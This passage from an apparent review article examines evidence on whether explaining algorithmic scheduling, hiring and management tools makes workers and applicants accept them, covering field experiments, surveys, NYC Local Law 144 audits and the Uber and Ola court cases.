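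This does not establish that the explanations made nurses more satisfied. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may be more inclined to look at them. Skill with the software could also have led to both satisfaction and use of the explanations, because a nurse who masters the preference screen gets better shifts and probably finds the explanations more easily. One nurse recalled being sceptical at first, then finding that the system worked well once she had learned to enter her preferences properly.

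The rise in satisfaction between the two halves of the year is no clearer as evidence that the explanations helped, because the rosters also improved. The share of preferences that the roster met went from 72% to 88%, and differences in workload between nurses halved. Every nurse also received an hour of training. Having more of their preferences met could have made nurses more satisfied even without the SHAP charts.

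Shia and colleagues argue that nurses would have been unlikely to keep using the system without the explanations, and point out that 148 of the 156 nurses had adopted it by the third month. However, no department used the same system without explanations, and a nurse can hardly opt out of her ward's roster.

Some of the figures are also puzzling. Novices supposedly worked exactly 69 shifts in each of four undesirable categories before the change and exactly 49 in each afterwards. The total of 164 night shifts for the first half of the year is far too low for eight hospital departments. The paper's claim that the system eliminated unfairness towards novices is based on these counts.

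The explanations covered only part of the decision. SHAP explained the model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on, but a separate program built the roster by balancing everyone's preferences, qualifications and rest periods. A nurse who wanted to know why she had to work on Saturday could learn that her fatigue score was low, but not that four colleagues had asked for the same day off. The system showed nurses only their own data to protect their colleagues' privacy. This is a sensible precaution, but nurses also need to know their colleagues' shifts to judge whether a roster is fair.

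The managers found the explanations useful in arguments. One said, "When someone questions an assignment, I can show them the SHAP explanation." All eight managers interviewed reported something similar, as did 21 of 24 nurses. Complaints may have become rarer because of the explanations, because the rosters were better, or because staff found it harder to argue with a chart than with a manager. Eleven nurses described remaining tensions over cases in which the system had overridden their preferences.

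### A model that employees can read

In a field experiment at a fashion company, employees who decide how many products to send to each store followed a model they could understand less often than one they could not (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). Unlike personnel decisions, these decisions are not about people with a stake in the result, and they can later be checked against sales figures. But the experiment is one of the few to vary interpretability in people's ordinary work.

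Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes a study at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the machine learning model and achieved better results with it.

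Interviews with 14 employees suggested why. When the simple model made a surprising recommendation, employees invented an explanation for its number, decided the model had missed something, and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. Overruling the model led to more empty shelves and lower revenue, even where the two models performed about equally well.

The models differed in readability, but they also used different data, and the employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex one. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the result to the colleagues' involvement combined with a model whose reasoning nobody could scrutinize. Because of these differences, the experiment cannot show what would happen if an employer added explanations to a model it already uses.

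The result also seems to contradict the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which participants acting as hiring managers followed an AI more often when they saw its reasoning. The difference may be that written reasoning supports one recommendation, while a formula helps readers argue against it. In hiring, some of those arguments would be good. A recruiter who sees that a model counts only years of experience may rightly overrule it for an applicant who learned the same skills in two years. Unlike the staff at Tapestry, she will rarely find out whether she was right.

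### Work and feedback from an algorithm

Warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba worked faster when they believed that an algorithm had assigned their tasks. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which ran for 15 days in 2019. It involved 50 workers, divided at random into two groups (Olin Business School, 2021). One group received lists of items to collect that seemed to come from an algorithm, and the other received lists that seemed to come from a person. The first group considered the assignment fairer and was 16% to 18% more efficient, according to McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and the researchers found it again with other workers.

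It was apparently enough for the warehouse workers that an algorithm does not favour anyone, and they did not need to know how it worked. In the scenario experiment by Pomrehn and Wehner, by contrast, German employees objected most to algorithms that allocate work. Those employees were imagining a system that tracked their eyes and voices, while the warehouse workers were judging a list of items in front of them.

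An employer could exploit the warehouse result by telling staff that an algorithm had written a list when a supervisor had actually written it. If only the staff's belief about who wrote the list matters, the deception would work until somebody discovered it.

Letting an algorithm assign work can also make results worse. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists than with the managers'. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers assigned at random to individual cases, raised the share by about 4 points, enough to offset most of that loss.

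Employees seem to react differently when AI comments on their performance. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment that found strong evidence of two effects. AI can improve the quality of feedback and so raise productivity, but employees who learn that the feedback comes from AI may think less of it and become less productive. A legal duty to disclose the use of AI may therefore make a good feedback tool less effective. Disclosure has other purposes, but employers cannot count on it to make staff more accepting of AI.

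### Seven months with a hiring tool

People's views of a tool can change once it rejects somebody they know. For *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) spent seven months observing the HR department of a large multinational, which they call MultiCo. They sat in on 110 meetings and 27 selection events and interviewed candidates, recruiters and developers. MultiCo had introduced games that scored how closely candidates' traits matched those of the company's top performers.

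The HR team worked hard to explain the tool. A pilot had suggested that human assessors favoured extroverts, although the company's top performers were less extroverted than its average employee. HR presented this finding at every final selection panel. Senior managers were impressed, and some wanted to play the games themselves.

The mood changed when the tool began to affect decisions. A sales manager was furious that his intern, whom he wanted to hire and who had already proved himself on the job, scored only 30%. HR replied that the company had to treat all candidates consistently, which did not satisfy him. Other managers feared that the company would end up "cloning people" and began to look for qualities that the games did not measure.

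Recruiters were less consistent than HR had implied. They had agreed on a fixed minimum score but could not fill the less popular programmes with it. They required at least 85% for a management programme in Germany but had to accept lower scores for a supply programme in Britain. When a candidate fell just short, someone might ask, "Can we give him a chance?" Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would have omitted what a rejected candidate needed to know, namely how many people had applied to the same programme and whether anyone had spoken up for her.

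After the games, candidates received a description of their traits, and some did not recognise themselves in it. One complained that his results were wrong and demanded that MultiCo delete his data, which it did. Others felt that they had only played a game and had no chance to show what they could do. The feedback did not gain these candidates' acceptance, but it allowed them to object.

Human assessors had turned down candidates with scores of 92%, and one candidate whom the algorithm would have rejected had received an offer because a recruiter was not yet using it. In the end, these results made the HR manager wonder whether the AI worked, while the head of the analytics team wondered whether the assessors were judging candidates well.

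*Hiring Algorithms* shows why there is no simple answer to whether MultiCo, a single company, accepted the tool. HR defended it while recruiters bent its rules, managers tried to get round it, and some candidates opened a second account to improve their scores.

### Being seen to follow the AI

Following an AI's advice can make a worker look bad. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether worry about this, which economists call an image concern, changes what people do. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to say what blurred pictures showed. After their first answer for each picture, they saw an AI's suggestion, which was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. An HR specialist then rated the freelancers, and a better rating improved their chances of a second job at twice the pay.

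For some freelancers, the HR specialist saw only how many of their final answers were correct. For others, she also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and they knew in advance that she would.

| | AI use hidden from the evaluator | AI use visible to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The freelancers gave up correct answers to look less dependent on the AI, although they knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's suggestion. In another group, the freelancers also knew that the evaluator had been assured that they all had a good track record, but this made no difference.

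Their worry was justified. Almog later had some of the freelancers rate one another and paid each rater according to the accuracy of a partner, who was more likely to be someone the rater had scored highly. The raters still gave lower ratings to people for using the AI, and three additional switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. When the freelancers could choose a sentence for their public profile, those who expected the profile to mention their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose one about confidence in their own judgement.

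The participants worked alone on pictures, with one stranger as the evaluator, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about teams. In a hiring panel, colleagues see each other's choices repeatedly. Under this pressure, a recruiter may overrule the tool to appear independent, or follow it to appear objective if her boss has praised its neutrality. If employers record how often recruiters overrule a tool as proof that humans really decide, recruiters who know about the record may overrule good recommendations for the sake of appearances.

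Explanations might reduce the problem, because a recruiter who can give a reason for following the tool looks less like someone who just clicked "accept". Almog did not test this. Explanations could also backfire if they only make a poor recommendation easier to defend to colleagues.

### A say in how the tool works

At Tapestry, involving a few colleagues seems to have made others more willing to follow a model that none of them could interpret. Most employees will never study a scheduling algorithm, and it may be reasonable for them to rely on a colleague who has. But how well founded their acceptance is depends on how well the colleague examined the algorithm and whether she could change anything.

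Involving people can change the tool itself. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, followed developers for two years as they built a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers had intended to do without the knowledge of hiring experts, but the two sides learned from each other and ended up combining machine learning with the experts' judgement. (The thesis *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (van den Broek, 2022) draws on three years with one vendor and its main client, so the two ethnographies may well describe the same company.)

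In the Taiwanese hospital, staff nurses had little influence. Four nurse managers and two specialists in clinical computing decided how much weight the scheduling program should give to each goal. The 13-member committee that oversaw the system included one elected representative of the nurses. Shia and colleagues recalculated the rosters with different weights and found that the weights matter a good deal. In the table, a higher unevenness figure means that the workload differs more between nurses.

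| Goal with extra weight | Preferences met | Unevenness of workload |
|---|---|---|
| None (the weights the hospital used) | 84.6% | 0.09 |
| Even workload | 79.3% | 0.07 |
| Nurses' preferences | 89.1% | 0.12 |
| Efficient staffing | 74.8% | 0.15 |

A nurse with small children might choose the third row, and a colleague who always ends up covering for others might choose the second. An explanation of an individual shift takes the weights as given. If nurses could vote on the weights, they would have some control over their working hours.

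Works councils, which employees elect to represent them, could negotiate over such weights. In Germany, an employer generally needs the council's consent to introduce technology that can monitor staff. A council can also address fears that no explanation will remove. One participant in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues worried that the HR department might use the optimised rosters to justify cutting jobs. Knowing that a shift change reduces overstaffing would hardly calm this fear and might even feed it, but a written agreement not to use the rosters for this purpose could reassure employees.

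Employees are plausibly more willing to accept a tool if their council has negotiated the terms, but none of the workplace studies described here compared companies with and without such an agreement. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because companies with strong councils may also pay better or have less to hide. Nor does a council's consent mean that every employee agrees. Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, point out that some nurses feel restricted in their autonomy, while others want more guidance so that nobody feels unfairly treated. A representative who belongs to one of these groups may not represent the views of the other.

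### Teams are more than the average of their members

Hardly any research measures whether a team accepts a tool, even in nursing, where rosters affect everyone on a ward. *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management* (2026), a review of the field, included 14 primary studies, only a few of which dealt with explainable AI or design around users' needs. Rollwagen and colleagues counted the suggestions each person accepted, and Shia and colleagues asked each nurse how satisfied she was. The observers at MultiCo followed whole groups but did not measure acceptance.

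Averages of individual answers can hide conflict within a team. Suppose two wards with ten nurses each rate a new roster from 1 to 5. On one ward, all ten give it a 3, and on the other, five give it a 4 and five give it a 2. Both wards average 3, but the second has a conflict, perhaps because half of the nurses get weekends off while the rest have to work them. An explanation could raise the average on that ward just by making the nurses who already like the roster like it more.

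Nurses on the same ward also share a manager, a workload and a coffee room, so their answers are not independent. When researchers compare wards, *n* nurses in groups of *m* provide only as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ)

independent people, where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between wards. The 156 nurses in Taiwan worked in eight departments, or about 20 in each. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 55 people, and if it is 0.3, as about 24.

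Shia and colleagues took the departments into account when they compared the two halves of the year, but they calculated the correlation between using explanations and satisfaction across all nurses. Suppose two of the departments had particularly good managers, who encouraged nurses to look at the explanations and dealt kindly with requests to swap shifts. The correlation for the whole hospital could then be positive even if the explanations had no effect on anyone's satisfaction.

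In a better study, researchers would randomly assign whole wards rather than individual nurses to receive explanations, because nurses on the same ward would show them to each other. With 20 nurses per ward and a ρ of 0.1, they would need about 25 to 30 wards to have a good chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. A large hospital group could run such a study by introducing the explanations in stages. Besides satisfaction, the group could record how widely opinions differ within each ward, how many shifts nurses swap after the roster comes out, how often managers change the roster by hand, and whether the same few nurses keep getting the Saturday shifts.

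## Surveys and interviews

In surveys and interviews, most groups ask for transparency about AI in personnel decisions. However, respondents usually don't have to give anything up to ask for it, and people who want an explanation may still not accept the tool once they have one.

### Managers who cannot follow the logic

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) reports a survey of mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff. Among managers whose firms used such software, 27% agreed that they could not follow the logic of its decisions or recommendations. In addition, 28% agreed that nobody in their workplace was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% that their firm did not adequately protect workers' health. Nearly two-thirds reported at least one concern.

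Yet 60% of the managers said that the software improved their decisions. The OECD attributes this to more information, speed and autonomy, all of which a manager can have without understanding how the software works. The managers were also judging their own decisions, and nobody checked whether these had improved.

The 27% may be too low, because a manager who wrongly thinks she understands the software would not report a problem. In the experiment by Kalff and Simbeck, the HR managers who rated their own AI knowledge highest understood the recruiting screen worst.

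Concerns do not seem to keep firms from using the software. Managers in the United States reported the most concerns, yet 90% of them work at firms with at least one such tool, and more than three-quarters work at firms with ten or more of the 15 types in the survey. Managers at firms with more tools also have more opportunities to notice a problem.

According to the managers, almost two-thirds of firms consult workers or their representatives about the software. But *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), points out that these consultations are mainly with managers.

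### Recruiters and HR departments

Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Foege (2026) interviewed 15 recruiters for *AI no matter what?* and sorted their answers using a theory that people weigh a technology's benefits against its risks and that trust influences how they see both. Transparency was a central basis of trust. To these recruiters, it meant knowing how the system arrives at a recommendation and what its limits are, according to the University of Münster's *What shapes recruiters' attitude toward AI systems in personnel selection?*. They viewed AI most favourably when it did standardised tasks or supported a human decision, and were more critical of it in complex assessments and fully automated selection.

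According to the university's summary, understanding a system fosters trust and consequently a positive attitude. Fifteen interviews can show only that recruiters believe this about themselves, because a recruiter who says she would trust a tool if she understood it is predicting her own reaction.

Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, found similar worries in Germany. They interviewed 14 HR managers, developers and other experts, held three group discussions with advisers and representatives of works councils, and surveyed 410 HR managers in February 2025. Many HR managers admitted they knew little about the technology and worried about opaque decisions, biased data and legal liability. They wanted AI to make recommendations and people to decide.

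Nevertheless, 183 of the 410 said they used AI tools informally, regardless of their employer's policy or the tools it provided. This is not necessarily hypocritical, since drafting a job advertisement with a chatbot is less risky than ranking applicants, but many people evidently use tools that save time without waiting for anyone to explain them.

Works councils often demand strict oversight of systems that assess staff, and some companies try to avoid discussing it with them. One consultant to works councils told Kalff and Simbeck that global companies increasingly move HR functions to service centres abroad, beyond the local council's reach. The interviews also suggest that a product's use of AI can be overstated to impress customers or understated to avoid a council's scrutiny.

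### Nurses who had never used the software

*Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* reports on four online group discussions held in May and June 2024. The 21 participants were nurses, supervisors and temporary staff from hospitals, nursing homes and home care in German-speaking Switzerland. None of them had used an AI-based scheduling system. The central questions for supervisors included "What features do you expect from an AI-based scheduling system?" According to the paper, 13 participants (62%) saw potential for more efficiency and fairness, while 8 (38%) were concerned about reliability and the loss of human oversight.

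These percentages are less precise than they look. The two groups add up to 21, which implies that each participant had either hopes or worries, but not both. However, *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli et al., 2025), a paper on the same discussions, reports that all participants expected AI to save managers time. Its results section also counts 22 participants instead of 21. The researchers summarised statements on a digital board during the discussions and used the recordings only for quotations and as a backup. This method is reasonable for collecting themes but unreliable for counting opinions, especially because people in a group influence one another.

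Many participants already found scheduling by humans opaque, even though the same formal rules applied to everyone. Some hoped that software would be neutral, because decisions would no longer feel personal. They also insisted that people keep the final say because, as one nurse put it, "A computer can't feel how someone's really doing."

One hospital let staff draw up their own schedules, but they were no more satisfied, because the same people often still got the unpopular shifts. Nurses who keep getting those shifts presumably need a different roster more than an explanation of the existing one.

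### What workers and applicants ask for

Most Europeans support a range of rules that would protect them from technology at work. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) is based on 26,415 interviews in the EU in April and May 2024. It found that 75% supported rules "ensuring transparency in human resources management" and 74% supported "banning fully automated decisions". Support was similar for protecting workers' privacy (82%), involving workers in the design and adoption of technology (77%) and limiting automated monitoring (72%).

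Because people could support every rule without choosing between them, these figures hardly show which one matters most to them. "Transparency in human resources management" could also mean anything from a notice that the employer uses AI to the reasons for a dismissal. According to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 84% think that AI needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This figure combines two subjects, and someone who cares only about privacy would probably agree too.

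In a Eurobarometer survey, 62% of respondents said they perceive "the use of robots and Artificial Intelligence in the workplace" very or fairly positively, so the support for rules does not reflect a general dislike of the technology.

Applicants express similar wishes. In a 2026 survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, only 19% of US candidates wanted less AI in hiring, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The rest wanted as much or more, with safeguards. The results appear below, beside those of a more demanding survey. Greenhouse has an interest in finding that customers need better AI rather than less of it, so the ranking of the safeguards is probably more reliable than the 19%.

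Hearing nothing may annoy applicants as much as an unexplained rejection. In a survey of front-line workers by Fountain, another software vendor, almost 20% said that the most frustrating part of applying was an automated rejection without a clear reason, according to HR Dive. But 32% had never heard back after their most recent interview, which employers could remedy with a short email.

### When people have to choose

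For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States pairs of hiring systems in June 2026 and asked, "Which system would you prefer to be evaluated by?" Each person made eight choices. The systems differed at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered safeguards such as an explanation or an appeal, so the same system could have both attractive and unattractive features.

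The table's right-hand column shows how much each feature raised the probability that people chose a system. The Greenhouse figures come from HR Dive and Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*.

| Feature | Share who want it (Greenhouse) | Effect on choice, in percentage points (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | – | 28.5 |
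| A human decides, or reviews the AI's decision | 38% | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | – | 15.6 |
| A human instead of AI on request | 46% | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 39% | 12.8 |
| Notice that the employer uses AI | 44% | – |
| Independent bias audit | 29% | 6.8 |

The two surveys covered similar but not identical features. For example, Greenhouse's candidates wanted to know what the AI measures, while Wang and colleagues offered a "meaningful explanation". Still, the comparison suggests that the survey format affects the answers. In Greenhouse's survey, slightly more candidates wanted an explanation than human review. In Wang and colleagues' survey, where people had to choose, a human decision counted about twice as much as an explanation. Bias audits came last in both surveys.

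People preferred systems with an explanation, choosing them 56% of the time and systems without one 44% of the time. This effect hardly depended on the system's error rate. It was only one percentage point larger at an error rate of 30% than at 10% (90% confidence interval from about −1 to +3 points). If people wanted explanations mainly to detect mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were common. They may see an explanation as a sign of respect, or they may doubt that it would help them overturn a rejection. The survey cannot distinguish between these reasons.

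Job seekers also cared surprisingly little about which applications a human would see. They preferred a system in which a human decides after the AI makes suggestions over one in which the AI screens applicants first, but only by 3 points. In the screening version, no human sees the applications that the AI rejects. Some participants may have overlooked this fact, or the mere presence of a human may have reassured them.

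The word "meaningful" probably also made explanations more appealing, since few people would object to a meaningful explanation that takes none of their time, but real employers may send explanations that are vague, late or wrong.

### How one questionnaire can produce a correlation

Because Wang and colleagues assigned the features at random, they could measure how an explanation affects stated choices. Most surveys instead ask people how transparent they find a tool and whether they trust it or would use it, then correlate the answers. The correlation can be strong even if explanations have no effect. Suppose a company gives its managers a shift planner:

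1. Some managers like it because it saves them an hour a week, while others dislike it because it crashes.
2. A questionnaire asks whether the planner is easy to understand. Those who like it answer generously, and those who dislike it do not.
3. The next question asks whether they intend to keep using it. The same managers again give the favourable answers.
4. The answers correlate, although nobody has read an explanation.

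If respondents' general opinion of the planner accounts for half of the variation in each answer and the rest is unrelated, the correlation between two answers is 0.5. Answering habits can raise it further, since some people tick "agree" for almost everything.

In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews (2026)*, a survey about software that analyses patients' reviews, people rated how important it was to understand the software's classifications and whether explanations would increase their trust. The answers correlated at 0.81, but the two questions may be nearly the same, since anyone who has just called explanations essential is likely to say that they would increase trust. Both questions measured opinions about explanations, not the effects of explanations.

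A more elaborate analysis does not solve this problem. Researchers often use a path model, which estimates several relationships at once and represents them as arrows, for instance from perceived transparency to trust and from trust to the intention to use a tool. They can estimate the strength of these relationships from the data, but they usually choose the direction of the arrows themselves.

Three questions from the survey by Wang and colleagues can illustrate this, although they did not build such a model themselves. Belief that employers have the right to use AI in hiring correlated at 0.65 with the intention to apply to such employers, which in turn correlated at −0.67 with the intention to withdraw. If the belief influences the intention to apply, and this influences the intention to withdraw, the belief and the intention to withdraw should correlate at

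0.65 · (−0.67) = −0.44

The actual correlation was −0.46, so the model fits well. But the product is the same if both arrows are reversed, or if the intention to apply influences both of the other answers. The three models differ in what causes what, and these correlations cannot show which model is correct. The same is true of the correlations between transparency, trust and intention to use.

The attitudes also poorly predicted the choices people made in the same survey. None of the three correlated above 0.14 with how strongly a person favoured systems with human involvement, partly because eight choices give only a rough measure of one person's preference.

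Researchers can reduce the problem by asking the questions weeks apart, which weakens the influence of mood but not of lasting opinions. It helps more to record what people received or did, as Shia and colleagues did with nurses' use of explanations. But only random assignment ensures that the people who see explanations are not just those who already like the system.

### Stated demand and actual behaviour

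Explanations are more popular in surveys than their effects in experiments would suggest. The nurse planners studied by Rollwagen and colleagues mostly praised the reasons on their screens but accepted about as many suggestions without them. People competing for a well-paid product test did not trust the selection more when they received an explanation. When workers chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide about a small payment, seeing the formula raised the share who chose the algorithm by only four percentage points.

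That last result does not clearly contradict the 12.8 points that Wang and colleagues found, because its confidence interval reaches 13. The tasks also differed. Job seekers may not imagine a formula when they read "meaningful explanation", and a feature stands out more in a table of six than in a real application.

Demand and acceptance can also differ because some people want reasons in order to overrule a recommendation or contest a decision.

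Surveys with representative samples are the best way to find out how common a concern is and whether it differs between groups. They can also inform legislation directly. If three-quarters of Europeans want transparency in personnel management, that is a reason to require it, even if transparency does not increase trust in the tools.

Employers would learn more by asking applicants what happened than by asking about trust. Applicants can say whether they received a reason for the decision, whether it matched their CV, and whether they knew whom to contact about a mistake. Employers can compare these answers with their own records.

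## Audits, compliance records and court cases

Since 2023, researchers, auditors and judges have checked whether employers and platforms give people the information the law requires. In many cases the information was missing or too general to use. None of these checks measured whether the people concerned accepted the tools more afterwards, so the only evidence on acceptance is indirect and comes from who complained or sued and what they did next.

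### 391 employers, 18 published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits and notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find them. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
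|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The true number of notices may be higher, because the law lets employers send them directly to applicants, and the students did not apply for any jobs. This does not explain the missing audits, because employers must publish those on their websites.

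The figures would indicate widespread noncompliance if the law covered all 391 employers, but nobody outside the companies knows how many it covers. The law applies only if a score has enough influence on the decision, and each employer judges this for itself. An employer that gives the score more weight than any other criterion must publish an audit, but another employer using the same model from the same vendor need not if it gives slightly more weight to experience.

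An applicant who finds no published audit cannot tell whether the employer doesn't use an AI tool covered by the law, is unaware of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or is withholding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many others break the law.

Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two sent audits. The other said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The law led this employer to avoid these tools in the city rather than explain them.

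### Suspiciously good results

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups. Only nine were below 0.8. US federal agencies generally see a ratio below that level as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also have good reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that breaks the law risks at most $547,500 a year in penalties, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not answer when the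 researchers asked about it. This does not prove that employers publish selectively, but the published ratios cannot be assumed to be typical.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. New York City keeps no public archive, and employers or auditors often overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

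Gerchick and colleagues also found that many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and that the tools could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule depending on these applicants' actual sex or race. For example, a tool might pass 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, along with 15 of another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If those 15 were all men and the other 35 were all women, the tool would have passed 65 of 115 men and 45 of 135 women, a ratio of 0.59. This worst case is unlikely, but a published ratio of 0.9 does not rule it out.

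Wright and colleagues found no audit report that explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three notices that mentioned what types of data the employer collected and used. One employer began its audit with a long statement saying it believed the law did not cover its tool.

### A hotline that misdirected complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, up to June of that year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). All 32 companies had already published audits (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local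 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*), so the department's check could not have caught an employer that had published none.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The low number is weak evidence that New Yorkers accept hiring software. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about such tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants who never received a notice also didn't know they had a reason to complain.

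The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to go beyond a mainly complaint-driven approach. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better training and complaint tracking. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, which would have been the most useful recommendation for learning what applicants think. It also declined to set up procedures for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to do so, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

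### What the Uber and Ola drivers asked for

Drivers in Europe have gone to court to obtain reasons for decisions about them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three such cases on 4 April 2023, two against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, one group of Uber drivers wanted to know how the app matches drivers with passengers, sets prices and calculates average ratings. Other drivers wanted the data behind Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the Ola case, the drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the allocation of rides.

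Uber had answered the first group's request with a PDF that described the personal data in general terms, and Ola had supplied digital files and copies of documents. The court ruled that this was not enough. Drivers must receive information complete enough for them to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. The court gave Uber a month to provide the data. The trade publication TaxiPoint reports that Uber also had to explain how it uses drivers' data and profiles to set pay and distribute work.

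The court's reasoning on pay could apply beyond taxis. The right to an explanation covers only decisions with serious effects, and a single fare hardly affects a driver. But the court considered the fares together, as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences". By the same reasoning, a court could find that a year of unpopular shifts seriously affects a worker, even if no single roster does.

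The main issue in the dismissal case was whether Uber's employees had meaningfully checked the software's results. Uber required two employees to agree before it closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, and the lower court had accepted this as meaningful human oversight, but the appeal court did not. Uber told the appeal judges that a team in Kraków had investigated each suspicion by hand, but it could not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator puts it. The court had no example of the team contacting and hearing a driver before making the final decision. It concluded that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, and that the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber had done so in his case, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

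An employer that says "a person always decides" will probably need records of what that person did, because a written procedure with two signatures convinced one court but not the next.

### After the judgment

The drivers did not get an explanation quickly after winning in court. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling in the case of two drivers, from Portugal and the United Kingdom. It ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The €584,000 equals 146 days at the daily rate. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said in a statement published by their union, ADCU, that Uber had so far refused to comply.

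In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch data protection authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, lists the resulting fines. In December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers. According to Fortune (2024), Uber had not disclosed how long it kept their data or which countries outside the EU it shared the data with. A second fine, in July 2024, concerned data transfers. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had deactivated accounts without any human involvement.

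The last decision covers suspensions for suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours, and both suspensions and permanent removals for low customer ratings. These suspensions and removals took place between 2018 and 2022, so some drivers waited about eight years for a regulator to confirm that a person should have been involved. Toby Sterling of Reuters reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber disputes this account and plans to appeal. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions were usually brief, and that drivers could contest them.

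The case has not led to acceptance, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. But these drivers had lost their income, so many would probably have objected to any explanation. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, a small share of those who use the app. No court file shows how the other drivers feel about being managed by software. The case also cannot show how drivers respond to a good explanation, since the dispute began because they did not get one.

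### Workday and Eightfold

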